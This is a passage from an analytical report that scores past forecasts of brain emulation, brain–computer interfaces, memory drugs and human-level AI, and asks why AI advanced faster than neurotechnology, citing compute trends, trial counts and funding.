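- the effect of hormones and other chemicals that spread between cells without following the wiring;
- how connections change as the animal learns.

Sandberg and Bostrom counted a complete scan, and even a full database of the brain's parts, as steps before emulation. In their view, the first real success would be a model that produced normal brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep and waking. The next model would have the species' full range of behaviour and ability to learn, and the one after that would keep the memories and skills of a particular animal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also separates scanning a brain from working out how its parts function, and calls a perfect scan "useless" without a functional model.

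The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much work copying a brain can take. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody had a model that reproduced everything the worm does.

Wiring alone can still predict a good deal about a brain's activity. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly connectome to build a computer model in which every neuron follows the same rule. Each cell adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. But the model had no hormones and could not learn, and its cells were silent unless stimulated.

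In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain map leaves out the nerve cord that controls the legs, so other software had to turn the model's output into steps. The demonstration was impressive, but it covered only a few behaviours and fell well short of the roadmap's standard for a whole species.

Larger simulations have sacrificed accuracy for size. In November 2025 a US–Japanese team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate nearly ten million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's entire cortex. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team built the model from data on many animals rather than copying the cortex of one mouse.

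| Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markram: a human brain built within ten years, 2019 | A small part of a rat's cortex | Missed by a wide margin |
| Kurzweil: able to scan the whole human brain, 2020–2025 | One cubic millimetre of mouse, a whole fly | Missed |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 computer matches the brain, 2020–2025 | Enough by the lowest estimates only | Cannot be settled |
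| Yudkowsky: uploading, 2040 | No animal emulated to the roadmap's standard | No sign yet |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: simple mammals emulated, about 2030–2040 | No mammal brain fully mapped | No sign yet |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: human emulation possible before 2050 | Computing power on the cautious trend, little else ready | Undecided |
| Bainbridge's contributors: all human brain connections mapped, 2050 | Less than a millionth mapped | Far behind |

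Emulation could still arrive by the middle of the century, particularly if AI speeds up the mapping, but it is already fairly clear that machine intelligence is coming first. The computer designer Jeff Hawkins predicted this order in 2004, when he argued that machines built on general principles would come before detailed copies of the brain. Others compared this to building an aeroplane before an artificial bird. Hawkins expected those principles to come from understanding the neocortex, but engineers built the successful machines without having to find out how it works.

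## Do systematic scorings show the same difference between software and biology?

They do in part. Researchers who scored long lists of old forecasts found that those about computing came true more often than those about health, biotechnology and most other fields. But few of these forecasts concern brain technology, and several of the most detailed scorings cover only Ray Kurzweil's forecasts.

### One hundred forecasts from 1967

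In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts independently rated every forecast for this check, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had materialised to 5 for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

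About 45% met that standard. Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field, including health and biotechnology. The four best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and cheap worldwide communication, and two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation.

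The gap is large, but the nine fields average only 11 forecasts each, so a few generous ratings could change a field's score a lot. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was. Business computing may have been a safer prediction than hibernation. Kahn and Wiener didn't make that distinction themselves, since they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

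### Armstrong's two scorings of Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the studies of AI predictions discussed earlier, organised a scoring of the 2009 predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through the forum LessWrong and a futurology group on Reddit. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them made a total of 531 judgements. Each received the statements in a different random order so that those who stopped early would not all judge the same ones.

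The scale ran from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). The instructions, published in the methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil*, gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. Judges were to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. They were not to give him the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording or to mark him down for stating the obvious.

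Of the statements they assessed, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, could choose which statements to assess and was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

In the spring of 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them judged every statement. The pandemic had just moved many lessons online, as Kurzweil had predicted. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, judges therefore had to ignore the pandemic and consider what had been true in 2019.

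Just over half of the judgements were "false", and another 15% were "weakly false". About 24% were on the true side. The judges were unanimous on five statements, all of which they called false.

Other studies would suggest a drop in success between the ten-year and the twenty-year forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38–39% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, against 14% of those for longer periods. Fye's team allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the date a forecast was made and the date it predicted. That rule is generous to long forecasts. In 2005, Bainbridge's contributors predicted the broadband brain interface for 2030, and their forecast would count as a success if the interface arrived at any time up to the middle of 2037.

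### Kurzweil's own marks

Kurzweil reached a very different result in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct" (meaning that they would come true within a year or two), 17 partly correct and three wrong.

| Judges | Year forecast | Statements | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
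|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Part of the difference comes from how he interpreted his own predictions. He had written that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the devices in a person's pockets and on their desk, and added that multi-core chips would soon raise the number. He had also forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. IBM was due to start one in 2012, and he treated the forecast as only a few years off.

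Kurzweil had a reasonable argument for leniency about dates. He wrote that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. If a machine passed the Turing test in 2033, he would lose his bet with Kapor, but his view of the future would have been closer than Kapor's. This argument is fair when the dispute is over whether something is possible at all. It does not help a company decide when to launch a product, which is how Kurzweil himself recommends using his forecasts.

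In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie criticised Kurzweil's grading of his own forecasts, before Kurzweil had released the full analysis. Rennie objected that Kurzweil defended some forecasts by their exact wording and others by a loose reading. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil had said computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant that they would shrink into phones and other small devices, many in his audience already owned such devices. Kurzweil also maintained that three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009, but their projected share of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015 was only about 6%, according to a 2008 market survey.

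The number of forecasts is a matter of judgement. Kurzweil counted 108 in the book when he replied to a critic in early 2010, then 147 that October, and Armstrong found 172 for 2009 alone. In one of the sentences Armstrong split, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads remained conventional. Counted as two forecasts, the sentence scores one miss and one hit, but as a single forecast it is wrong because the interesting part, about intelligent roads, did not come true.

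A stricter scorer can therefore reach a much lower figure. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and judged 7% of them accurate. He used a different list from Armstrong's, so the two results can't be compared directly, but any percentage quoted for Kurzweil should come with an explanation of how the scorer divided the text into predictions and interpreted them.

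### Software, devices and the body

In 2020 a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had predicted software much more accurately. His theory does not predict this gap. He argued in 2010 that medicine had just become an information technology and would therefore improve exponentially, as computing had.

The table compares named examples by the judges' average scores, where 1 is true and 5 is false. A proper test would label all 105 statements about 2019 by type and compare the average score for each type. Named examples are weaker evidence because people usually single out a statement for being extreme or striking.

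| Type | Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software | People use translation programs in ordinary conversation | True only shortly before 2020, in the reader's view |
| Software | Most computing goes to neural networks and "genetic algorithms" | Neural networks in wide use, genetic algorithms much less so |
| Software and politics | Strong encryption spreads, but privacy remains a major issue | 1.4 |
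| Devices | Phone calls routinely include 3D images projected into the eyes | 5 |
| Devices | A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available | 5 |
| Devices | Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | Judges strongly disagreed |
| Devices | Chips built from carbon nanotubes are common | A total miss, in the reader's view |
| Body | Life expectancy exceeds 100 | 78.9 in the US |
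| Brain | Scientists recognise that the brain has many specialised regions | Over 46% of judges could not decide |

The software forecasts did better. The neural-network entry is the most impressive, since few people in 1999 expected the method to matter so much. But the unanimous failures were about virtual reality, which depends on displays, touch equipment and people's willingness to use them, so they show only a gap between software and physical devices. The brain entry is hardly a forecast, because anatomists had long known about specialised regions.

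That leaves life expectancy as the only clear biological test in the table. The 78.9 figure comes from a personal blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), but the forecast was too far off for the exact number to matter. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu found that the US gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year. At that rate, going from 78.9 to 100 would take about a century.

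Some software forecasts also failed. Kurzweil had expected that by 2009 programs would do most of the teaching in schools, leaving teachers to look after motivation and well-being, and that cars would drive themselves on intelligent highways. Both needed changes in institutions or roads as well as better programs.

Some readers of Armstrong's results proposed a simpler explanation: Kurzweil gets the events right but expects them about ten years too soon, or twice as fast as they happen. If so, software and biology should be late by similar proportions. The phone that translates in the speaker's own voice took 26 years instead of the predicted ten, or 2.6 times as long. After more than 20 years, life expectancy had hardly moved towards 100. No single correction fits both, which supports the idea that the type of technology matters.

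Another reader looked for groups of statements that judges had rated similarly and found no strong pattern, with the largest explaining only 14% of the variation. This is weak evidence against a sharp division by type, but the reader did not label the statements first and was not sure they had run the analysis correctly.

Military forecasts provide a check that does not depend on Kurzweil. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020 and had ten senior US Army scientists score them. The scientists rated overall accuracy as quite high, but accuracy depended strongly on whether a technology mainly gathered and processed information or mainly produced physical effects. The scoring standard was easier to meet than Armstrong's because a tested prototype in any developed country was enough, even if nobody was using it. Several medical brain implants would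 meet that standard, but Kurzweil's forecast that most people would have a brain implant would still fail.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have not matched the good record of other computing forecasts, although human-level AI is also mostly a matter of software. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 of these predictions and found that experts disagreed widely with one another and gave answers much like those of non-experts. The predicted date was most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

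AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reanalysed the same collection. The median date by which forecasters thought AI was more likely than not to exist was 2037. Forecasters predicted similar waits before and after 2000, apart from a handful of predictions made before 1980 that were probably more optimistic. If they had been measuring progress towards a fixed goal, later forecasters should have predicted shorter waits. Older forecasters did not predict systematically longer or shorter waits than younger ones, so there is no sign that forecasters simply placed AI within their own lifetimes.

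2037 nevertheless looks like a reasonable estimate, or even a late one, after the advances of the early 2020s. A group's median can be sensible even when its members have little basis for their answers, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The collection also over-represents optimists, because people who announce a date in public tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey.

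### A sceptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and critic of AI hype, has scored his own predictions in public. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions and, as Brooks (2021) recalls, promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. He dated many of them "no earlier than" a given year and others "by" one. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) marks correct predictions in green, those that were too pessimistic in red and those that were too optimistic in blue. Pale blue marks events that still haven't happened years after his earliest date. Without pale blue, a sceptic could score well by predicting "not before 2025" for things that never happen.

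Brooks also tracked other people's dates for self-driving cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), he reported that none of those predictions had come true, even late. By then he had also marked one of his own self-driving predictions as too optimistic. By 2026, however, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. The industry correctly predicted that the cars would come, but its dates were too early, as Brooks had argued. Driving is a software problem with physical consequences, and its forecasts resemble the device forecasts in Kurzweil's book, which also came true later than expected.

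### Too few forecasts about the brain

These collections contain very little about neurotechnology. Kott and Perconti left out biological warfare and had no medical category. Albright's list grouped health with other human subjects, and the only neurotechnology example Armstrong names is the statement about brain regions.

The closest match is a set of 18 scenarios about mental health care, which Kott and Perconti also describe. In 1981 forecasters expected nine of them to happen within 30 years and nine not to. They were right about 13, or 72%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably did better than chance. But half of the forecasts were that something would not happen, and the subject was health care, not devices or drugs that raise ability. The evidence that enhancement forecasts did poorly therefore comes mainly from the individual cases,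 and the wider scorings support it indirectly.

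## Which ways of reasoning failed, and which held up?

Forecasters of the 2000s disagreed about dates, but many of them reasoned in similar ways. They tended to go wrong when they applied a growth rate, timetable or assumption from one technology to another, and did better when they extended a trend measured in the technology they were forecasting.

### Applying computing's growth rate to biology

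Brain scanning and life expectancy have improved far more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He reasoned that medicine and brain science were turning into branches of computing, so they should improve about as fast as computers, which double in power every year or two. Armstrong and colleagues point out that he treated evolution, technology and computing as examples of one trend. They add that forecasters who group cases this way rarely justify it beyond a general resemblance.

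In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording based a forecast on brain science's own rate of growth. They examined 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the largest number of brain cells recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They calculated that at this rate researchers should be able to record about 1,000 cells at once within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) finds that this largely came true, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands.

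Later estimates of the growth rate are higher. According to xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), Stevenson lowered the estimated doubling time to six years and then, with other statistical models, to between 4.5 and 5.6. xcorr's own model, which lets progress speed up over time, gave 3.6 years for electrodes and slightly under two for imaging, in which microscopes film cells that light up when active. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaging experiment that covered a million cells, about a tenth of a mouse's cortex. But the light signal is much slower than the cells' activity, so imaging shows only roughly when each cell fired.

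The comparable figure for AI is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts its growth at a factor of five a year for leading language models since 2020 and 4.4 a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(10/*T*) in a decade.

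| Quantity | Growth rate | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Brain cells recorded at once, older estimate | Doubles every 7 years | 2.7-fold |
| The same with electrodes, fastest estimate | Doubles every 3.6 years | 7-fold |
| The same with imaging | Doubles every 2 years | 32-fold |
| AI training compute since 2010 | 4.4 times a year | 2.7 million-fold |
| AI training compute since 2020 | 5 times a year | 10 million-fold |

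At the older rate, going from 1,000 cells to all the roughly 86 billion in a human brain would take 26 doublings, or more than 180 years. Stevenson and Kording also extrapolated, and they were about right because they used the rate for the thing they were forecasting, so extrapolation itself was not what failed here.

DNA sequencing is the best support for Kurzweil's inference. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, showed that the cost of sequencing had fallen faster than Moore's law would imply. By his figures, the first human genome cost billions of dollars in 2003, and a better one cost under $2,000 eight years later. But sequencing is done by machines outside the body, and cheap genomes did not bring large gains in intelligence. The Uncertain Future had treated the $1,000 genome as a milestone on the way to embryo selection. Sequencing reached that price by about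 2020, but researchers still could not predict intelligence well from a genome. Kording warned that data alone would not explain how people think.

### Why neither growth rate measures ability

Increasing computation a millionfold does not make a machine a million times more capable, and doubling the number of electrodes a person has does not double how fast they communicate.

*Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately a decoder could infer which way someone wanted to move a cursor. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 96 to 192 helps about as much as going from 192 to 384. By the paper's calculation, some of the weaker implants would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes to match a computer mouse.

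What the electrodes record also matters. In one mouse study described by Urai and colleagues, only about 18% of cells in the main visual area responded to the test images. A decoder set a speed record with only about 200 cells by reading imagined handwriting, which gives it more information than straight movements do, according to the Simons Foundation's *Cracking the Neural Code in Humans* (2022).

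Computation is an equally poor measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by 6 points a year for older types of language model. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Growth in training computation did not more than double, so better methods must explain much of the change. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's small 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took less than twice as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it is far better at mathematics and programming.

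The AI index and the accuracy of brain decoding both rise by roughly equal steps as their inputs multiply. If each doubling adds one step, the number of doublings is a better guide than the millionfold figure. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months and the number of recorded cells about every seven years, so AI gets about 16 doublings for each one in brain recording. The steps are in different units, and nobody can say how many points on an AI index equal a given improvement in cursor control. Still, 16 to one is a large advantage, though much more modest than a millionfold one.

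### Treating a laboratory demonstration as nearly a product

The NSF report, BT and Cyberkinetics all predicted that brain interfaces would leave the laboratory sooner than they did. In 2005 it seemed reasonable to expect products within ten or fifteen years, because people had already spelled words with brain signals, monkeys had steered cursors, and Matthew Nagle was using an implant.

Laboratories still produce demonstrations that look close to a product. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* describes a flexible, wireless chip with 65,536 electrodes, about 8,000 times as many as the implant on sale in China. The chip can record from 1,024 electrodes at a time and has worked for up to two weeks in pigs and two months in monkeys. A patient would need it to work for years, and researchers can only test that by leaving it implanted for that long.

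A demonstration is still good evidence that something is possible, and in software it often means that a product is close. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in June 2017, and ChatGPT, which uses it, was open to the public by the end of 2022. Self-driving cars took about 15 years, from 2005, when five vehicles finished a DARPA desert race, to 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public. Brain implants took about 28 years to go from the first long-term human user to the first approval. A working program can be running on millions of computers the next day, whereas each new implant requires brain surgery.

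### What medical base rates would have predicted

Better reference classes were available in 2005. A forecaster could have looked up how long earlier implants took to go from first patient to approval, then added that time to the date of the first long-term brain–computer interface implant. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, by Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, dates that implant to 1998. The table also includes a count from 2004, when Nagle received the type of electrode array that most later participants used.

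| Earlier implant | First patient | US approval | Wait | BCI approval, counting from 1998 | Counting from 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-brain stimulator for tremor | 1987 | 1997 | 10 years | 2008 | 2014 |
| Cochlear implant | 1961 | 1984 | 23 years | 2021 | 2027 |
| Visual-cortex implant for blindness | About 1968 | None by 2005 | Over 37 years | After 2035 | After 2041 |

China approved the first medical product in March 2026, between the two dates derived from the cochlear implant. That comparison deserves only limited credit, because in 2005 nobody knew which row was right. The starting point is also debatable. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* dates the pioneering cochlear work to the 1970s, which would cut the wait to about ten years. The deep-brain stimulator was quick partly because it used pacemaker technology and did not have to decode anything. Still,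 a forecaster who used the middle row would have predicted the date of the first medical product to within five years.

The same cases were much clearer evidence about healthy people. By 2005 cochlear implants had been on sale in the US for two decades, and people with normal hearing were not buying them. Nothing in that record supported forecasts that brain interfaces would be in ordinary workplaces by 2022 or that most people would have implants by 2029.

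Drug development has base rates too. In 2004 Ismail Kola and John Landis calculated that about 11% of the drugs that large companies began testing in people during the 1990s won approval, and about 8% of those for the brain and nerves. At that lower rate, Sententia's count of 40 memory drugs in human trials would have implied about three approvals, all as treatments for patients. Even this was too hopeful for Alzheimer's disease, for which US regulators approved no new compound between 2003 and 2021. An approved drug would then have had to help people with normal memory, and there was no established success rate for that.

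### Treating restoration and enhancement as one path

Many forecasters assumed that a treatment would improve until it restored normal ability and would then exceed it. Kurzweil expected implants to spread from disabled people to everyone else, and Sententia thought healthy people were the likely next market for memory drugs.

BrainGate's measurements show one problem with this. Hahn and colleagues scored people without paralysis at 6.29 when they used an ordinary mouse. A typical implant scored about a third of that, and the best three scored above 4.5. A third of normal control is a large gain for someone who cannot move, but a healthy user would do better with a mouse. Neuralink's fastest users have since passed the average mouse user, but no one has shown that a healthy person would gain anything from the surgery.

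Drugs and memory implants have a different problem. They seem to help most when something is wrong, so better treatments will not necessarily improve a healthy brain.

Some technologies first made for people with injuries or disabilities have spread to healthy people. Surgeons developed much of plastic surgery to rebuild the faces of soldiers wounded in the First World War, and it later became a large cosmetic industry. Audiobooks began in the 1930s as records for blind people. In both cases healthy customers got something they wanted and could not get more easily in another way. Brain interfaces do not yet meet that condition, because healthy people already have easier ways to use a computer. Inferring wider use from medical use is therefore not always wrong, but it needs a separate argument about what healthy buyers would gain.

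### Assuming that AI must wait for an explanation of the brain

It seems that nobody can build an intelligent machine without knowing how the brain produces intelligence. Kurzweil accepted this and concluded that such machines would arrive once scientists had reverse-engineered the brain. The median dates in Bainbridge's survey follow the same order: a brain map, then a computational account of beliefs and desires, then a machine equivalent to the brain. This is consistent with the contributors having reasoned the same way, but doesn't prove that they did.

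The same assumption, that machine intelligence requires an explanation of the mind, had once made people optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of earlier AI forecasts, cites a history of the field in which the first researchers saw their ignorance of human thought as a minor problem that they would solve within years. Fifty years later, it looked like a problem for the next century. People in the two periods disagreed only about how long the explanation would take. Engineers then skipped that step by training networks on text.

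Forecasters did not apply the rule consistently. Bainbridge's contributors expected devices to enhance thinking by 2030, twenty years before they expected the brain map. They seem to have thought that building an intelligent machine would require a theory of the mind, but that improving a brain would not. The reverse turned out to be closer to the truth. The memory drugs failed partly because researchers did not understand how memory works, while AI developers made progress with systems whose inner workings they could not fully explain.

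In 2005, however, the assumption was reasonable. Nobody had built a general-purpose intelligence by any method, and the brain was the only working example. Neuroscience also gave engineers useful ideas, since the networks that first recognised photographs well owed part of their design to studies of the visual cortex in cats. The mistake was to conclude that because understanding the brain would help, it had to come first.

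### Using AI's past disappointments to predict its future

AI researchers had promised too much before, so a cautious forecaster might assume that they were doing it again. Charles Platt made this point when he complained to Vinge that AI had been promised "within thirty years" for thirty years. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass human intellect in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

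But there were fewer such failures than people remember. Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that. A second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow jobs. So forecasts of human-level machines failed mainly in one period, not in a regular cycle. Some of the most famous quotations from this history are also doubtful. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

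The best argument for caution is that it worked well for a long time. Anyone who bet against the optimists between 1960 and 2000 would have won almost every year. Armstrong and colleagues contrast the Dartmouth proposal with the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no standing in AI, who turned out to be right. This record gave people good reason to distrust confident insiders and the dates they predicted.

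Forecasters could not use the record of earlier failures to work out how much later to expect AI. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as he expected. Stretching Kurzweil's 1999 forecast for 2029 by the same factor would move it to 2119, which already looks much too late. Rayhawk and colleagues warned in 2009 that extrapolations from historical data "may very easily break because of changes in context", and this applies to extrapolating from a run of failures too. The researchers who failed in the 1960s had almost no computing power by later standards. Once that changed, their failures were much weaker evidence about what would happen next.

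In 2005, brain technology had no comparable history of famous failures because hardly anyone had tried to sell it. That may be one reason its forecasters were so confident, though a lack of failed forecasts can simply mean that a field is new.

### Inferring capability from computing power

Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge all compared computers with estimates of the brain's processing power, and expected machine intelligence around the time computers matched it or some time later. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second. IBM's Sequoia supercomputer reached that speed in 2012 but was no more intelligent than other computers.

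The same year, the University of Toronto's AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising photographs. Epoch AI estimates that its whole training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ calculations, which Sequoia could in principle have done in 24 seconds. So by 2012 what was lacking was programs that could turn computation into ability, and no one could predict from hardware alone when those would appear.

Computing power was nevertheless the right thing to watch. Once researchers had a method that improved with more computation, the amount they used grew about a billionfold in 13 years, from AlexNet to xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Yudkowsky missed this, as did the AGI-09 participants, who expected a huge increase in funding to make little difference.

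Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power even gives sensible numbers when applied to training. A computer running at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second does about 6 × 10²³ in a year, twice as many as it took to train GPT-3. In twenty years, roughly the time a person needs to grow up, it does 1.3 × 10²⁵. Leading models passed that level of training in 2023 and 2024, when they began to do well in professional exams. The match could easily be luck, because published estimates of the brain's power differ so widely that a forecaster who had chosen another one could have been wrong by decades.

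### Feedback loops

Researchers in the two fields learn from their mistakes at different speeds, which explains several of these failures. Hawking and Anissimov had both made versions of this argument by 2009, and it has held up better than most.

BrainGate enrolled 14 people between 2004 and 2019. Each had one or two arrays of 96 electrodes, and the main design change that Hahn and colleagues mention is an increase in electrode length from 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Researchers learned little about the design from some of the failures. One array probably never sat properly in the brain because its wires were under tension during surgery. Another participant's signals dropped after the socket on her head hit her headboard. The remaining differences between people are still unexplained. Possible causes include the disease, the exact position of the array, the surgery, the manufacturing and the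 body's reaction, but 14 people are too few to separate them.

The whole field has the same difficulty. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people with long-term implants for movement, communication or touch from 1998 to 2023, fewer than three a year. On average, participants stayed in a trial for about three years. More than half had the type of array that BrainGate first used in 2004. The team found a quarter of the participants only through press releases and personal contacts, so researchers could not easily learn even from the trials that took place.

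AI developers can try an idea on a small model in hours or days and run hundreds of variations at once. Training the largest models takes much longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading models have become about 1.4 times longer each year and will approach nine months by around 2027. It expects runs longer than that not to be worthwhile. But developers can improve a finished model in weeks by training it further instead of starting again, and they can test it on thousands of problems the same day.

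The best evidence for this explanation comes from within the field of brain–computer interfaces. Decoders improved quickly once researchers could test new software on recordings they already had, while electrodes changed slowly. The patients, disease and sponsors were the same for both, but a new electrode took longer to try than a new decoder.

Fast feedback isn't enough, though. A stimulant takes effect within hours, and the makers of brain-training games can compare two versions on thousands of users in a week, but neither stimulants nor games have made healthy people much more intelligent. AI developers had fast feedback and also an input, computation, that reliably improved results when they added more of it. Nobody has found a similar input for a healthy brain, and a larger dose of a stimulant mostly brings more side effects.

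### Did money and demand make the difference?

A rival explanation is that AI advanced further than brain technology because it received more money. The sums are certainly unequal. Platt (2026) reports in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* that Neuralink raised $600 million in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or about $600 million every five hours.

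Higher spending also explains most of the growth in training compute. The cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold. Over ten years at those rates, spending grows about 280,000-fold and performance per dollar only 54-fold. On a fixed budget, AI developers would have had a 54-fold increase in compute over a decade, not much more than the 32-fold increase in brain imaging.

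Imaging supports the argument that demand drives progress. xcorr attributes its fast growth to phone cameras and telecommunications, whose huge markets made good light sensors cheap. AI was similarly lucky that video games created a mass market for graphics cards. No similar market supports the development of electrodes for the human brain.

Public money also sped up implant research. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found only 16 participants and four research groups in the 15 years before 2014. After the US BRAIN Initiative and Europe's Human Brain Project began funding the field, the number of groups more than quadrupled. In the next ten years 51 people received implants, or about five a year, up from about one.

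However, money alone does not explain the order of events well. AlexNet came from a university, and the very large investments followed once it was clear that larger networks worked better. Drug companies had plenty of money and a huge market for memory drugs, and still failed. In China, the health insurance authority gave the new implant a billing code within 48 hours of its approval, according to Platt, but few prescriptions had followed by mid-November.

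The effect of funding is also hard to separate from the nature of the technologies, because investors prefer projects that show results quickly. An AI company that triples its budget can buy roughly three times as many chips and use them right away. An implant company with three times the money can run more trials at once, but it still has to wait five years to learn whether an implant lasts five years. Nobody has given brain interfaces anything like AI's budget. With that much money they might have advanced much faster, though they would probably still have trailed AI.

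## Can human augmentation keep pace with AI from here?

Stephen Hawking argued in 2001 that direct links between brains and computers would let machines add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Neuralink and several newer companies now give much the same reason for their work. People who say that humans can keep pace with AI often run four claims together, and each depends on different evidence:

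- brain implants will let people match AI;
- people who use AI tools will stay ahead of AI working alone;
- AI will speed up neurotechnology enough to close the gap;
- enhanced humans could catch up if governments paused AI.

### The case for implants in 2026

Elon Musk argues that anything that made people communicate faster would improve alignment, meaning the fit between what AI does and what people want. In a television interview reported by 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he put peak human output at about 100 bits a second and communication between computers at trillions. He said that for an AI working at that speed, dealing with a person would be like a person talking to a tree. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) adds that he admitted today's devices fall far short of the interface he has in mind.

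Musk's shorter-range forecasts have done badly. In August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), he was confident that an implant user would outperform a professional video-game player "in the next year or two". Two years later, Neuralink was still comparing its users with average mouse users. On 31 December 2025, he forecast "high-volume" production and fully automated surgery during 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed in Awesome Capital's *Neuralink plans 'high-volume' brain implant production by 2026, Musk says* (2025). In November 2026, the company had only just received permission for its pivotal trial, and Silverman notes that the announcement didn't give the trial's size, length or end date.

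Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can raise their intelligence, according to *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026).

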